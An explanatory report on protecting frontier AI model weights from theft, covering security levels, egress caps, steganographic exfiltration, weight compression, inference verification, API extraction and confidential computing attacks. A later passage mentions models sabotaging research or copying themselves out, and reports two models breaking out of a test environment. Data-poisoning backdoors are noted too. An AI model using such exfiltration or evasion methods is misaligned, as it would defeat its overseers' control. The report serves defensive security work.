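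The weights should never be copied to a staff laptop, but an attacker may still be able to reach them through one. A hacker who controls an engineer's laptop can use whatever access the engineer has. At SL2, that could be enough to copy the weights. At SL3, the hacker would get only the hardened interface, and a second person would have to approve anything unusual. SL4 replaces ordinary computers with simpler ones that have fewer functions to attack.

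### Why nobody can buy SL5

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable. Existing products and standard practices could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state, and RAND thought companies would probably need help from national security agencies. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* has since proposed a national programme to reach SL5.

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is working on the parts of SL5 that take longest to prepare. It wants leading AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Thiergart and colleagues wrote its first draft standard, dated March 2026. The acknowledgements include security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, who do not necessarily endorse all of the draft.

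The draft describes an SL5 Network that has no connection to the outside world but can link several of the company's own sites. It contains Weight Enclaves, each in a single building, which hold the weights and only the systems that must work with them directly. Every program in an enclave must first pass testing and receive a digital signature. The draft also calls for a physical limit on how quickly data can leave, so that a thief who got past every other defense still could not take all the weights in a reasonable time.

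The buildings follow American rules for rooms where officials handle top-secret intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier, and the rules forbid wireless devices, as well as windows except where safety codes require them. The computer racks in an enclave need shielding that weakens radio emissions by 100 decibels, a factor of 10 billion in power. A company can't easily add all this to an existing data centre.

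Staff fall into five tiers. Only members of the highest may enter unescorted, and even they must always have another authorised person with them. Applicants fill in a private version of the US government's security clearance form, and the company screens them again every 13 to 18 months, depending on their tier. People in the higher tiers must also report foreign contacts and give notice of travel. But a private employer can't use a government's records and legal powers, and Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether private vetting can ever be good enough. They also ask how far a company can monitor staff under the privacy laws of states such as California and Illinois.

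Chips are another obstacle. The draft calls for processors that protect the weights even if an attacker controls the rest of the computer or gets hold of the hardware. Current processors don't meet that standard, and manufacturers need years to design such features, so AI companies must request them long before they need them.

An isolated network still has to take in training data, some of which could plant a backdoor in a model or manipulate it. The draft requires staff to hold all outside data in a separate area until it passes screening. But according to the draft, no available method can reliably catch what a sophisticated attacker might hide in the data. This may be the most serious gap in the plan, since better buildings and stricter vetting would not fix it.

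### What SL5 would cost in research speed

Nobody has published a measurement of how much SL5 would slow research down, but the draft's rules give some idea of where the delays would come from. Researchers could not write and run code interactively inside a Weight Enclave, because each program would need testing and a signature first. If testing and signing took four hours, a figure chosen only for illustration, a researcher who used to try ten small changes to an experiment in an eight-hour day, one after another, could try only two. Running several versions at once would recover some of the lost time, but not when each change depends on the result of the one before.

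The draft's rules might make it impossible to train one model across several sites. Such sites normally exchange updates over fast links throughout the day, but the draft bars enclaves from connecting to each other and requires couriers to carry large transfers on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that sites could exchange updates by courier once a day for some kinds of training, but they call the idea speculative. They would relax the ban on connections if someone could show that long-distance links are safe from the most capable states.

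The draft applies its strictest rules only inside the enclaves, to limit the damage. In the rest of the SL5 Network, researchers can test ideas quickly, and AI systems can use machines with limited privileges to run experiments they wrote. This would help with a great deal of routine work, but much less with research that needs direct access to the weights, such as fine-tuning or studying how a model works inside.

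A larger drawback is that no part of the SL5 Network is open to the public, so a company could not sell access to a model from inside it. Thiergart and colleagues envision a company close to automating its own AI research, which may gain more from using a model internally than from selling access to it. Few companies could afford to keep their main product off sale, so SL5 makes more sense for a small number of unreleased models.

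### How good the evidence is

RAND based the levels mainly on expert judgement. It interviewed 32 people, 14 of whom worked for frontier AI companies. Most of those who gave feedback on the scores commented on only a minority of the vectors. The published scores are a rough consensus. RAND overruled experts only when known cases contradicted them, for example when an expert thought a class of attacker was incapable of an attack it had already carried out.

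Past breaches, including those of American intelligence agencies and Iran's secret nuclear programme, provide good evidence that the attacks work but very little evidence that a given security level would stop a given attacker. Nobody has published a trial in which a state's best hackers attacked an SL4 data centre and failed. The record also leaves out attacks that nobody has noticed. An earlier RAND study found that a zero-day typically went five years before an outsider discovered it. RAND accepts that it may have underestimated the strongest attackers as a result.

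The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. Some insisted that a company must limit access to the weights to a few tens of people at most, which others called unnecessary or unrealistic. SL4 and SL5 are therefore best read as informed guesses about what would help, and a company that meets either benchmark can't be sure that its weights are safe.

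The scores are also from 2024, and AI has since become much better at finding software flaws. If ordinary gangs can now find dozens of zero-days, SL3 may no longer stop the gangs it was designed to keep out. Nevo expects AI to strengthen less well-funded attackers in particular. Models may also act as insiders. Thiergart and colleagues mention that a model could sabotage research or copy itself out, but they leave specific defences against this to later versions of their draft. Since two OpenAI models broke out of a testing environment in July 2026, those defences look more urgent than the draft's timetable implies.

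The levels are also hard to turn into something an inspector could check. RAND says that its benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, based on input from 21 experts, found that no security standard existed specifically for AI data centres. Ordinary standards do not transfer easily. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that monitoring methods from office networks may not handle the volume of data in AI systems, which would be a problem for SL3, since it relies heavily on monitoring.

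The American standards agency NIST has started on this work. Guo and Tomlinson (2026) published a draft study of threats and gaps, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, in July. The agenda for a NIST workshop (NIST, 2026) lists a RAND talk on an SL3 standard and a talk on the Task Force's plans for SL5. An SL3 standard would probably be useful sooner, since companies could meet it without new chips or buildings.

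### Protecting the methods as well as the file

RAND has since extended its framework to cover the techniques and know-how that go into making better models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists 44 attack vectors and adds five levels for protecting this knowledge, ISL1 to ISL5. It keeps the original levels but renames them WSL1 to WSL5, with the W standing for weights, to avoid confusion.

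A company needs a suitable weight level before it can meet an insight level, partly because stolen weights can reveal some of the methods behind them. The two levels need not match, so a company might choose WSL4 for its models and ISL2 for its methods if it thinks spies are more interested in the models.

The methods are worth stealing because a thief who had them could share in the gains from better algorithms. For language models tested between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months, a gain of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8 times, per year.

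Methods are harder to guard than weights because they can fit into a short conversation, so defences designed for large files, such as central storage and output caps, do little to protect them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rely instead on dividing up the knowledge so that few people know the whole of an important technique. At the highest levels they also consider limits on researchers' travel and communication, which they expect to hurt productivity more than protecting weights does. The experts they consulted thought every class of attacker, including amateurs, had a good chance of getting secrets out of people. If a company secures its weights but lets its researchers talk freely, spies may approach the researchers instead.

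## Limiting how fast weights can leave a data centre

RAND's SL4 includes a limit on how fast data can leave, which security engineers call egress limiting. The limit helps because a frontier model fills terabytes, while an answer from it is usually a few kilobytes of text. If a data centre can send out only as much data as its customers' answers need, an intruder who has reached the weights must move them out slowly and stay unnoticed the whole time. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) points out that the limit holds whatever method the intruder uses, since nobody can take more data than leaves the data centre.

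### The arithmetic of a slow theft

The time a theft takes is:

T = S / (C × R)

S is the size of the file, C is how many times smaller the thief can make it, and R is the rate at which the thief can get data out. Suppose the file is 2 terabytes and the thief can leak 100 gigabytes a day:

no compression: 2,000 GB ÷ 100 GB per day = 20 days

16-fold compression: 2,000 ÷ (16 × 100) = 1.25 days

16-fold compression, and a check that lets through only 1/200 of the leak: 2,000 ÷ (16 × 0.5) = 250 days

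If a theft takes 250 days, free models may well have caught up with the stolen model by the time the thief has all of it. The defenders also have longer to notice. If they have the same chance p of noticing each day, a theft lasting T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T. With a 1% chance per day, the 1.25-day theft succeeds 99% of the time, the 20-day theft 82% and the 250-day theft only 8%. But with a 0.1% chance per day, even the 250-day theft succeeds 78% of the time. So a cap helps much less if the company is bad at spotting intruders.

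### Hiding weights in ordinary answers

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates how long a theft might take from a service like the one that ran GPT-4. The attacker has already broken into the server that runs the model and can read the unencrypted weights, but can't physically remove a drive. The defender inspects outgoing traffic and lets through only what looks like normal output. The attacker therefore uses steganography, hiding pieces of the weights in answers to fake customer accounts. For example, the choice between two synonyms can stand for a 0 or a 1.

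Brown and colleagues assume a model of 1.8 trillion weights at 2 bytes each, or 3.6 terabytes. The thief runs up to 200,000 accounts, which is 0.2% of 100 million daily users, and hidden data makes up at most 10% of what those accounts receive. An average user gets ten pages of text a day, or about 30 kilobytes:

30,000 bytes × 200,000 accounts × 0.1 = 600,000,000 bytes, or 0.6 gigabytes a day

3,600 GB ÷ 0.6 GB per day = 6,000 days

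At the limited rate, a thief would need more than 16 years to copy the uncompressed weights out of the data centre. If the thief can compress the model by a factor of 32, it takes 188 days. At an assumed 0.1% daily chance of detection, compression raises the thief's chance of success from about 0.25% to 83%.

The picture changes if users also receive images, speech or video, because these files are so much bigger than text. Putting the highest of Brown and colleagues' estimates into the formula gives these times:

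| What an average user receives each day | Without compression | With 32-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, one image and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

The shortest times are hard to believe because the calculation keeps the daily chance of detection fixed however much the intruder does, a limitation Brown and colleagues acknowledge. Compressing trillions of weights on a hacked server also uses computing power that someone might notice is missing. A company can avoid much of the problem by producing speech and video on separate machines, so that the server holding the language model's weights sends out only text. This works less well when the language model generates images and speech itself.

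### How small a stolen model can get

Developers already compress models to make them cheaper to run, usually by no more than four times, since the compressed version still has to work quickly and well. A thief can compress a model much further because it doesn't have to run well during the transfer, and the thief can repair it afterwards with some extra training.

Brown and colleagues tested this on two small open-weight models from Alibaba. They replaced groups of weights with the nearest match from a short list of typical patterns, rebuilt each model from the list, and fine-tuned it. They then measured its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, on which random guessing scores about 25%.

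| Model | Bits per weight | Times smaller | MMLU score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | 1 | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 8 | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 14 | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 28 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | 1 | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 5 | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 7 | 61.2 |
| | 1.5 | 11 | 48.5 |

Brown and colleagues describe the result at 1.15 bits as 16-fold compression, though it is closer to 14-fold. The smaller model lost only 1.6 points at that size. Repairing it took 1 billion tokens of training, about 0.014% of the 7 trillion it was originally trained on. If the same share were enough for GPT-4, which cost an estimated $78 million to train, the repair would cost around $11,000. The thief would also need hardware that can train the model as well as run it, which is a bigger obstacle than the price. A model with random weights scored 25.6 after the same repair training, no better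 than guessing, so the repaired model's abilities came from the stolen weights.

The larger model did much worse. At 1.5 bits per weight it lost about half of its advantage over guessing, and even at 3 bits it lost 5 points. But it received only 50 million tokens of repair training, a twentieth of what the smaller one got, so it is hard to tell whether larger models lose more performance when compressed or this one just needed more repair training.

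Brown and colleagues suspect that larger models are easier to compress. They estimate that a thief could compress Meta's Llama-3-70B 160-fold, to 0.1 bits per weight. At that ratio, a 2-terabyte file would shrink to 12.5 gigabytes. They base this on the rebuilt weights staying numerically close to the originals, but they did not fully test what the rebuilt model could do, so 160-fold compression remains a worrying guess. Results from the two repaired models support somewhere between 5-fold and 14-fold compression with modest losses, but neither model had more than 7 billion weights. A multiple-choice exam may also miss damage that would show up in long programming tasks, where small mistakes accumulate.

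With 5-fold compression, the 20-day theft in the opening example takes four days, and with 14-fold compression it takes less than a day and a half. A developer therefore can't assume that a thief has to move the full size of the stored file.

### Changing the weights to slow or trace a thief

Brown and colleagues also tested three defences that alter the weights. Compression exploits similarities between weights, so for one defence they fine-tuned a small model to make its weights less alike. After 100 million tokens of training, the model was only 3 to 10% harder to compress. If a thief had to move 10% more data, the 1.25-day theft would take three hours longer.

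Brown and colleagues also tried changing the weights repeatedly while the model was running, an idea from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. Many different sets of weights produce exactly the same answers. If the server keeps switching between these equivalent sets, a piece stolen in the morning won't work with a piece stolen in the afternoon. However, the thief can convert every piece to one standard arrangement before combining them. Brown and colleagues did this for one layer of a model and had it working again after a few dozen steps of training. Rebuilding every layer at once was much harder, but they still concluded that the defence is not enough on its own.

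Brown and colleagues' preferred defence was a watermark, a hidden 128-bit code that records when and where a particular copy of the model was running. It could help the owner recognise a stolen copy and trace it to a server, but it doesn't slow the theft. Adding the watermark takes a tenth of a second, and they could still read it after fine-tuning the model on 1.2 million tokens. That was a mild test, because the thief in their own scenario compresses the weights severely and then repairs them with 1 billion tokens of training, about 800 times as many. They also did not test the watermark against deliberate attempts to remove it.

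### Making legitimate answers smaller

A company can set a lower cap on outgoing data if it compresses the answers it sends to customers. Language models are very good at compressing text, because the sender has to transmit almost nothing for words the model predicts well. Rinberg and colleagues compressed real chatbot conversations to 18% of their original size this way, and to 9% with versions of the model adapted to each subject. They reduced solutions to competition maths problems to between 3 and 4% by asking the model to rewrite them more briefly, although the customer then gets the rewritten text instead of the original.

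If compression let a company cut its cap from 100 gigabytes a day to 10, the 1.25-day theft would take 12.5 days. The company would need a matching model outside the protected servers to turn the compressed data back into text. The two copies would have to agree almost perfectly, because a tiny difference in rounding between two machines can garble all the text after it.

Rinberg and colleagues also tested a far tighter limit, based on the game Twenty Questions. A small model drafts an answer and asks a large one ten yes-or-no questions about it, so the large model sends out only ten bits. They used two of Anthropic's models, Haiku as the small one and Opus as the large one. Depending on the test, this method fixed between 7% and 72% of the problems that Haiku had got wrong but a stronger model could solve. A company could keep its most dangerous model behind such a limit and let customers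 talk only to the small one.

The results don't yet justify much confidence in that plan. On the easier tests, Haiku improved almost as much when it answered its own questions, so most of the benefit came from taking a second look. Opus also had the correct solution when it replied, which it would not have with a real customer's problem. Rinberg and colleagues add that thieves could use the same compression methods to steal more secrets under a given cap.

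### Checking that answers came from the model

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) had earlier proposed a different way to slow a thief, by checking whether the model would really have written a given answer. A language model chooses each token partly at random, using random numbers generated from a starting number called a seed. With the same weights, question and seed, it should choose the same tokens again. The company therefore logs every question, answer and seed, and a separate, trusted server recalculates a random sample of the answers. If an intruder has changed words in one of them to hide data, the recalculated tokens won't match.

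Checking an answer takes less computing time than generating it, because the verifier already has the full text and can process every token in one pass, while the original server had to produce them one at a time. The verifier also needs to check only a small sample of messages. If 1% of messages contain hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

Honest answers don't always match exactly, because rounding varies with the hardware and with how many customers the server is handling at once. In tests by Rinberg and colleagues, this could change about 2% of tokens. The verifier therefore scores how likely an honest server would have been to produce each token, and flags the implausible ones. An intruder can avoid being flagged only by hiding data where the verifier would accept more than one token. A choice between two acceptable tokens can carry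 one bit, and a choice among four can carry two.

Rinberg and colleagues tested four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion weights. They gave each model 500 prompts from real conversations and generated up to 500 tokens per answer. With the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, a thief limited to the choices the check accepts could send less than 0.5% of the information they could have sent without it, which would make the theft at least 200 times slower.

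The 200-fold slowdown is calculated from the number of tokens the verifier would accept. No one tried to smuggle weights past the verifier, and a real thief would have trouble using all of those choices. But the prompts came from ordinary users, and a thief would look for questions where the verifier accepts many different tokens. Rinberg and colleagues leave open how much that would help.

The figure also compares the check with having no defence at all, when every token can carry about 16 bits. A thief who already has to write natural-looking text, as in the scenario of Brown and colleagues, can hide only about 5 bits per word. With roughly 1.3 tokens per word, the check cuts this to:

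16 bits × 0.005 × 1.3 ≈ 0.1 bits per word

For that thief the slowdown is about 50-fold, which would still lengthen the theft of a compressed model through text from 188 days to about 26 years.

It is less clear how often the verifier would flag honest work. The paper's abstract gives a false-positive rate below 1%, but its list of contributions gives 0.01%. The rate applies to each token, so a 500-token answer would produce up to five false alarms on average at the higher rate, while about one answer in 20 would produce a false alarm at the lower rate. Investigators could handle the lower rate by looking for accounts or machines with unusually many flags, but at the higher rate they would have many more false alarms to sort through.

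Rinberg and colleagues assume that the attacker can fully control the inference server and the customers' questions. They still need the verifier to run the right code and the logs to include every message, and the attacker must not know which messages the verifier will pick. The attacker must also not control the seeds. Otherwise, an intruder might keep trying new seeds until the model happened to write an answer containing the right hidden bits, and every token of that answer would pass the check.

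The main tests did not cover a common way for companies to speed up their services, in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to accept or reject. Checking a sample of answers after they have gone out also can't stop a theft that takes minutes. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that the verifier could hold back answers until they pass, but the company would then have to check all of them, and customers would wait longer.

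### What customers can learn by asking

Everything so far concerns an intruder inside the company's servers. Customers can also learn a little about the weights by sending questions. A cap on outgoing data doesn't prevent this, because they infer the information from normal answers.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. Inside a language model, the last layer takes a list of h numbers and turns it into a score for each of the tokens the model knows. There are far more tokens than numbers in the list, so every set of scores is a mixture of the same h patterns:

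scores = W × (list of h numbers)

W is the grid of weights that makes up the last layer, and h is the width of the model. Someone who collects more than h sets of scores can find h by counting the independent patterns in them. They can also recover W, except for a linear transformation that no outsider can undo. Carlini and colleagues found widths of 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. They also found the width of the much more widely used gpt-3.5-turbo, and estimated that recovering its full last layer would cost less than $2,000.

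The method depended on customers being able to see the probabilities of the leading tokens and adjust the scores of tokens they chose through the companies' interfaces. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues warned them. A year later, *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) still described OpenAI's interface as offering score adjustments and the probability of the most likely token. The paper used these to uncover hidden prompts, not weights. Companies typically return only the top 5 or 20 probabilities, according to *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-$K$ Censored API Access* (2026). Customers can still work out the total probability of the missing tokens, because all the probabilities add up to 1.

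Weights can still leak when a provider hides the probabilities altogether. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) describes an attack in which a customer only needs to adjust tokens' scores and see which token the model chooses. Computers store large numbers less precisely than small ones, so the same adjustment can round differently depending on the hidden score it is added to. Under the conditions Chen and Gong set, this reveals the exact scores of two tokens in at most 52 queries. They used the method to reconstruct the last layer of one small model, a grid of 512 by 64 numbers. They also found a simple remedy. Subtracting the highest score from all the others before making the customer's adjustment removed the leak in their tests, without changing which tokens the model chose.

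None of this comes close to stealing a model. Carlini and colleagues also tested their method on the 65-billion-weight version of LLaMA, whose last layer holds 8,192 × 32,000 weights, or about 262 million, 0.4% of the total. They explain that earlier methods for recovering whole networks don't work on production language models, partly because those models are too large and complicated. Distillation is the more serious problem for a company worried about its customers.

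### Ways around a cap

A cap on total output may be nearly useless for a popular service, because the service sends out so much text. In Brown and colleagues' scenario, 100 million users receive about 3 terabytes of text a day, more than the size of a 2-terabyte model. A cap that high protects the weights only if another measure, such as traffic inspection or limits on individual accounts, keeps a thief from using most of it.

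Caps work much better for unreleased models. If 5,000 employees each received 30 kilobytes of text a day, the total would be 0.15 gigabytes. Even if a thief used that whole allowance and compressed the model to a sixteenth of its size, taking it out would require 833 days. AI agents that write code around the clock produce far more text, but much of it can stay inside the protected network. A cap therefore best protects the models that a state would most want to steal, provided that researchers will tolerate it.

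The cap has to apply to the combined total leaving every place that holds the weights. If ten sites each allow 100 gigabytes a day, an intruder with access to all of them can take a different tenth of a 2-terabyte model from each and finish in two days, even without compression. Rinberg and colleagues describe an extreme version in which 10,000 servers each leak one ten-thousandth of the model before anyone can react. The equipment that enforces the cap also needs protection, since an intruder who controls it can raise the limit.

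A thief may find it easier to take weights out through the developer's own tools than through the answers sent to customers. An employee with valid credentials, or a hacker using them, could copy a checkpoint to outside cloud storage. Rinberg and colleagues also warn that a fine-tuning job might leave weights in a folder that other users can read. If the thief already has an encrypted backup of the weights, they need only the 32-byte key, which is too small for any practical cap to stop. An intruder could send the key by slightly varying the delay between tokens, without changing the text of any answer.

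Finally, someone could bypass the network by carrying the weights out on a portable drive. Brown et al. and Rinberg et al. both exclude this from their calculations. A company has to prevent it with guards, locked rooms and the kind of isolation that the SL5 draft describes.

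## Keeping weights encrypted while they are in use

Encryption protects weights in storage and on the network, but a server has to decrypt them before a chip can calculate with them. Methods for calculating directly on encrypted numbers are far too slow for large language models. A popular model runs all day, and its weights stay readable the whole time. Asad and Grunseid (2026) explain in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that weights on an ordinary server can be read by anyone who controls the machine's basic software or can access its hardware.

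Confidential computing, which RAND asks for from SL4 upwards, is meant to protect weights while they are in use. The processor sets aside an area of memory that even the machine's operator can't read, and the developer sends the decryption key only to machines that can prove they have this protection.

### How a server gets the decryption key

The proof is a signed report from the hardware, and engineers call the process attestation. It goes roughly like this:

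1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each processor and publishes a certificate that lets outsiders recognise signatures from genuine chips.
2. When the server starts a protected area, the processor calculates a short number, the measurement, from the software loaded there. Changing one character of the software produces a completely different measurement.
3. The server asks the developer's key server for the decryption key, and the key server replies with a random number. The processor puts this number and the measurement into a report and signs it. The random number stops anyone from reusing an old report. The AI chip, usually a graphics processor or GPU, supplies a signed report of its own.
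4. The key server checks the signatures, looks for the measurement on a list of programs the developer has approved, and makes sure that the hardware has its latest security updates.
5. If everything matches, the key server sends the decryption key in a form that only the protected area can open.
6. Software in the protected area decrypts the model and passes the weights to the GPUs over encrypted connections.

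If any check fails, the server is left with a file it can't read.

Sources disagree about whether the weights stay encrypted in GPU memory. Asad and Grunseid write that they do. In *CloakLM*, Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) say that NVIDIA's chips only control who may read that memory, and that the weights are stored there unencrypted because decrypting them at every read would be too slow. Jain and colleagues are probably right, since the encrypted channels that Asad and Grunseid list are all connections to or between GPUs. The difference matters if an attacker can probe the memory directly.

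### Whom the developer still has to trust

Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes confidential computing as separating the company that runs a chip from the company that secures it. A developer that rents servers needs to trust the cloud company less, but it has to trust NVIDIA and either Intel or AMD to have designed their chips well and guarded their signing keys.

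The company also has to trust its own staff, because anyone who can add a program to the approved list can approve one that copies the weights out. A measurement identifies a program but does not show that it is free of mistakes. If a flaw in approved software lets a customer take control of it, the customer can reach the decrypted weights inside the protected area, and only a safeguard such as a cap on outgoing data can prevent the customer from copying them out. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) warn in their July research agenda, *AI Security Priorities*, that even the most advanced systems of this kind rely on dozens of components, any one of which could expose the weights if an attacker took it over.

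The protection also has edges. It covers a group of linked GPUs and the processors that control them, but Jain and colleagues say that it does not cover the ordinary network between racks, and that one unprotected machine in the chain is enough to break it. An NVIDIA B200 has about 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so a trillion-weight model stored at 2 bytes per weight needs:

2,000 GB ÷ 183 GB ≈ 10.9, or 11 GPUs

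That is too many for the eight-GPU machine that Asad and Grunseid tested, though the same model at 1 byte per weight would fit on six GPUs. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, which extends the protected group to a whole rack, should hold either version.

### Three cheap attacks on protected memory

In 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on memory that was supposed to be protected. Each used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module, so the attacker needed physical access to the server.

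| Attack | Memory type | Cost of equipment | What it exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 (older) | Under $1,000 | The key that signs reports for SGX, an Intel protection system |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 (older) | Under €50 | The contents of memory protected by Intel's SGX, which the attacker could also change; it broke AMD's SEV-SNP as well |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 (newer) | Under $1,000 | Keys that sign reports for SGX and for TDX, Intel's newer system; secret keys from a program running under SEV-SNP |

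WireTap extracted its key in less than 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. Battering RAM needed only limited access to the server's motherboard, according to KU Leuven, the Belgian university that led the work. Earlier research had estimated that spying on a server's memory in this way would cost around $170,000. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) did it with second-hand parts, tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

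WireTap and TEE.fail only observe memory traffic and do not break the encryption itself. They work because recent server processors encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way every time, so an eavesdropper can notice when a value recurs and, for some secrets, work out what it is. Intel's older design for personal computers avoided this weakness but could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. The newer design protects up to a terabyte, which an AI server needs.

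TEE.fail is the most worrying of the three for AI companies. The attackers also had to modify the server's operating system, but a dishonest cloud operator could do that easily. With a stolen signing key, the attackers could forge reports that unprotected machines were secure. NVIDIA's scheme relies on the main processor's report to verify the rest of the machine, so Chuang and colleagues passed its checks by presenting a GPU report from a different computer. If a thief did this to an AI developer, the key server would release the decryption key and the thief could decrypt the entire model on an unprotected machine.

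Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the research does not change the company's position that it does not promise its products will stop physical attacks like this. AMD took the same view in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and said it did not plan any mitigations. This is consistent with what both companies had told customers before, but it is awkward for anyone who bought the technology to avoid having to trust the building's operator.

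The hardware has changed little since. Intel and AMD issued software fixes for BadRAM, a 2024 attack by some of the researchers behind Battering RAM. For TEE.fail, Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no update can change how current processors encrypt memory, and the researchers expect the attack to keep working for the foreseeable future. Some blockchain services that relied on the technology now check that a machine is in a known data centre, or accept only particular processors.

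A frontier developer could fairly easily keep a list of its own processors, because it or its cloud partner should know where every server is. If the key server refuses processors that are not on the list, a thief gains nothing by buying a similar machine and extracting its key at home. A technician who extracts the key from a listed machine can still pass the key server's check. Confidential computing on today's chips therefore protects well against remote hackers but much less well against people with physical access to the machines, so guards and locked rooms are still needed. It also falls well short of the draft SL5 standard's requirements for processors.

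### What the protection costs in speed

Asad and Grunseid ran the same models on the same machine with confidential computing switched on and off.

| Workload on B200 GPUs | Cost of protection |
|---|---|
| Answering on one GPU, standard software | 35 to 39% less output |
| Answering on one GPU, adapted software | Under 1% less output |
| Answering on four GPUs (229-billion-weight model) | About 1.5% less output |
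| Answering on eight GPUs (same model) | About 3% less output |
| Training on eight GPUs, 16-bit numbers | 10 to 13% more time |

Most of the large slowdown on standard software comes from how the main processor sends commands to the GPU. Protection adds about 12 microseconds to each command. In a small test program that sent 181 commands for each step of text generation, each step took 2.41 times as long with protection on. When the program recorded the commands once and sent them as a single batch, each step took 1.04 times as long.

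Software can't remove the slowdown from encrypting traffic between GPUs, which is why encryption slows training more. Training one model with 8-bit numbers took 24% longer with encryption. The encrypted traffic also slows short answers more than long ones. On eight GPUs, output fell by about 14% for answers of 256 tokens but by only a few per cent for answers of 2,048, because much of the traffic comes from processing the question, and a long answer spreads that overhead over more tokens.

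Both authors work for the company Confidential.ai, and they tested speed but did not test security. An independent repeat would be useful, especially on a service that spans many machines. Protected mode blocks the fast direct transfers between machines that large services often use, and the authors did not measure the effect on speed.

Older chips did worse. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested two open-weight models on a single rented H100. They report that total output dropped by 17.7% for the smaller model and 21.1% for the larger. However, they divided the difference by the slower speed. Measured against normal speed, the drops are:

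smaller model: (1,458.65 − 1,239.26) ÷ 1,458.65 ≈ 15.0%

larger model: (993.80 − 820.31) ÷ 993.80 ≈ 17.5%

Users also waited 22 to 28% longer for the first token. The larger model reached its limit at about 32 simultaneous requests with protection on and about 40 with it off. A company that tested only under light load might therefore buy too few chips. Part of the gap between the H100 and B200 results may come from software rather than the chips, but Wang and colleagues did not trace where the time was spent. They had also switched off Secure Boot, which checks a machine's software as it starts, so the system they tested was not fully secured.

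For a developer that needs the output of 10,000 unprotected chips, the difference is considerable:

3% loss: 10,000 ÷ 0.97 ≈ 10,300 chips

15% loss: 10,000 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 11,800 chips

Needing 300 extra chips is a modest burden for protecting a model that cost billions, but 1,800 extra is harder to accept when every AI company is short of chips.

### What developers have said about it

The leading developers have all endorsed the technique. Gekker and colleagues report that OpenAI has called for extending this kind of protection to AI chips, that Anthropic has published a joint white paper on confidential inference, and that Google DeepMind's safety framework specifies it for the highest-risk models. Gekker and colleagues also describe projects between Microsoft and OpenAI, and between Amazon and Anthropic, to put it into routine use.

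Jain and colleagues say that most models still run without confidential computing, and Gekker and colleagues see a substantial gap between demonstrations and working systems. The mundane obstacles include the difficulty of investigating faults when engineers can't look inside the protected area, and the lack of a common industry format for attestation reports. The more than 20 leaders and experts whose views shaped the agenda ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among its priorities, but did not list it among the ten most cost-effective.

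### Scrambling the weights in memory

CloakLM, developed at Georgia Tech, requires no special hardware and tries to make a copy of GPU memory useless to a thief. Ordinary software loads a model's layers in order and stores each one in large unbroken blocks, so someone who copies the raw memory can work out where each layer begins and rebuild the model. CloakLM loads the layers in a random sequence, scatters the weights across memory in 2-megabyte pieces, and fills the connection between the main processor and the GPU with meaningless traffic to slow down a thief. The GPU has a map of where the pieces are, so the model runs as usual.

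Jain and colleagues assume that the server running the model is trustworthy and that attacks come from another customer's machine, another GPU on the same network, or a device attached to the wiring. CloakLM does not protect against an intruder who takes over the server, because that intruder can read the map. Jain and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their aim as making theft harder.

In their main test, an attacker copied the GPU's memory and tried different orders of the pieces until the model gave a known correct answer. Without CloakLM, the attacker rebuilt 11 gigabytes of a model in about eight hours. With it, the attacker couldn't rebuild even 64 megabytes in that time. The arithmetic makes this unsurprising:

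64 MB ÷ 2 MB = 32 pieces

32 × 31 × 30 × … × 1 ≈ 2.6 × 10³⁵ possible orders

But a thief with time and computing power might work out the order a few pieces at a time, because each piece still contains about a million readable weights. Brown and colleagues have already undone a different kind of rearrangement in one layer of a model. Jain and colleagues did not test CloakLM against any attack of this kind, so its real strength is unknown.

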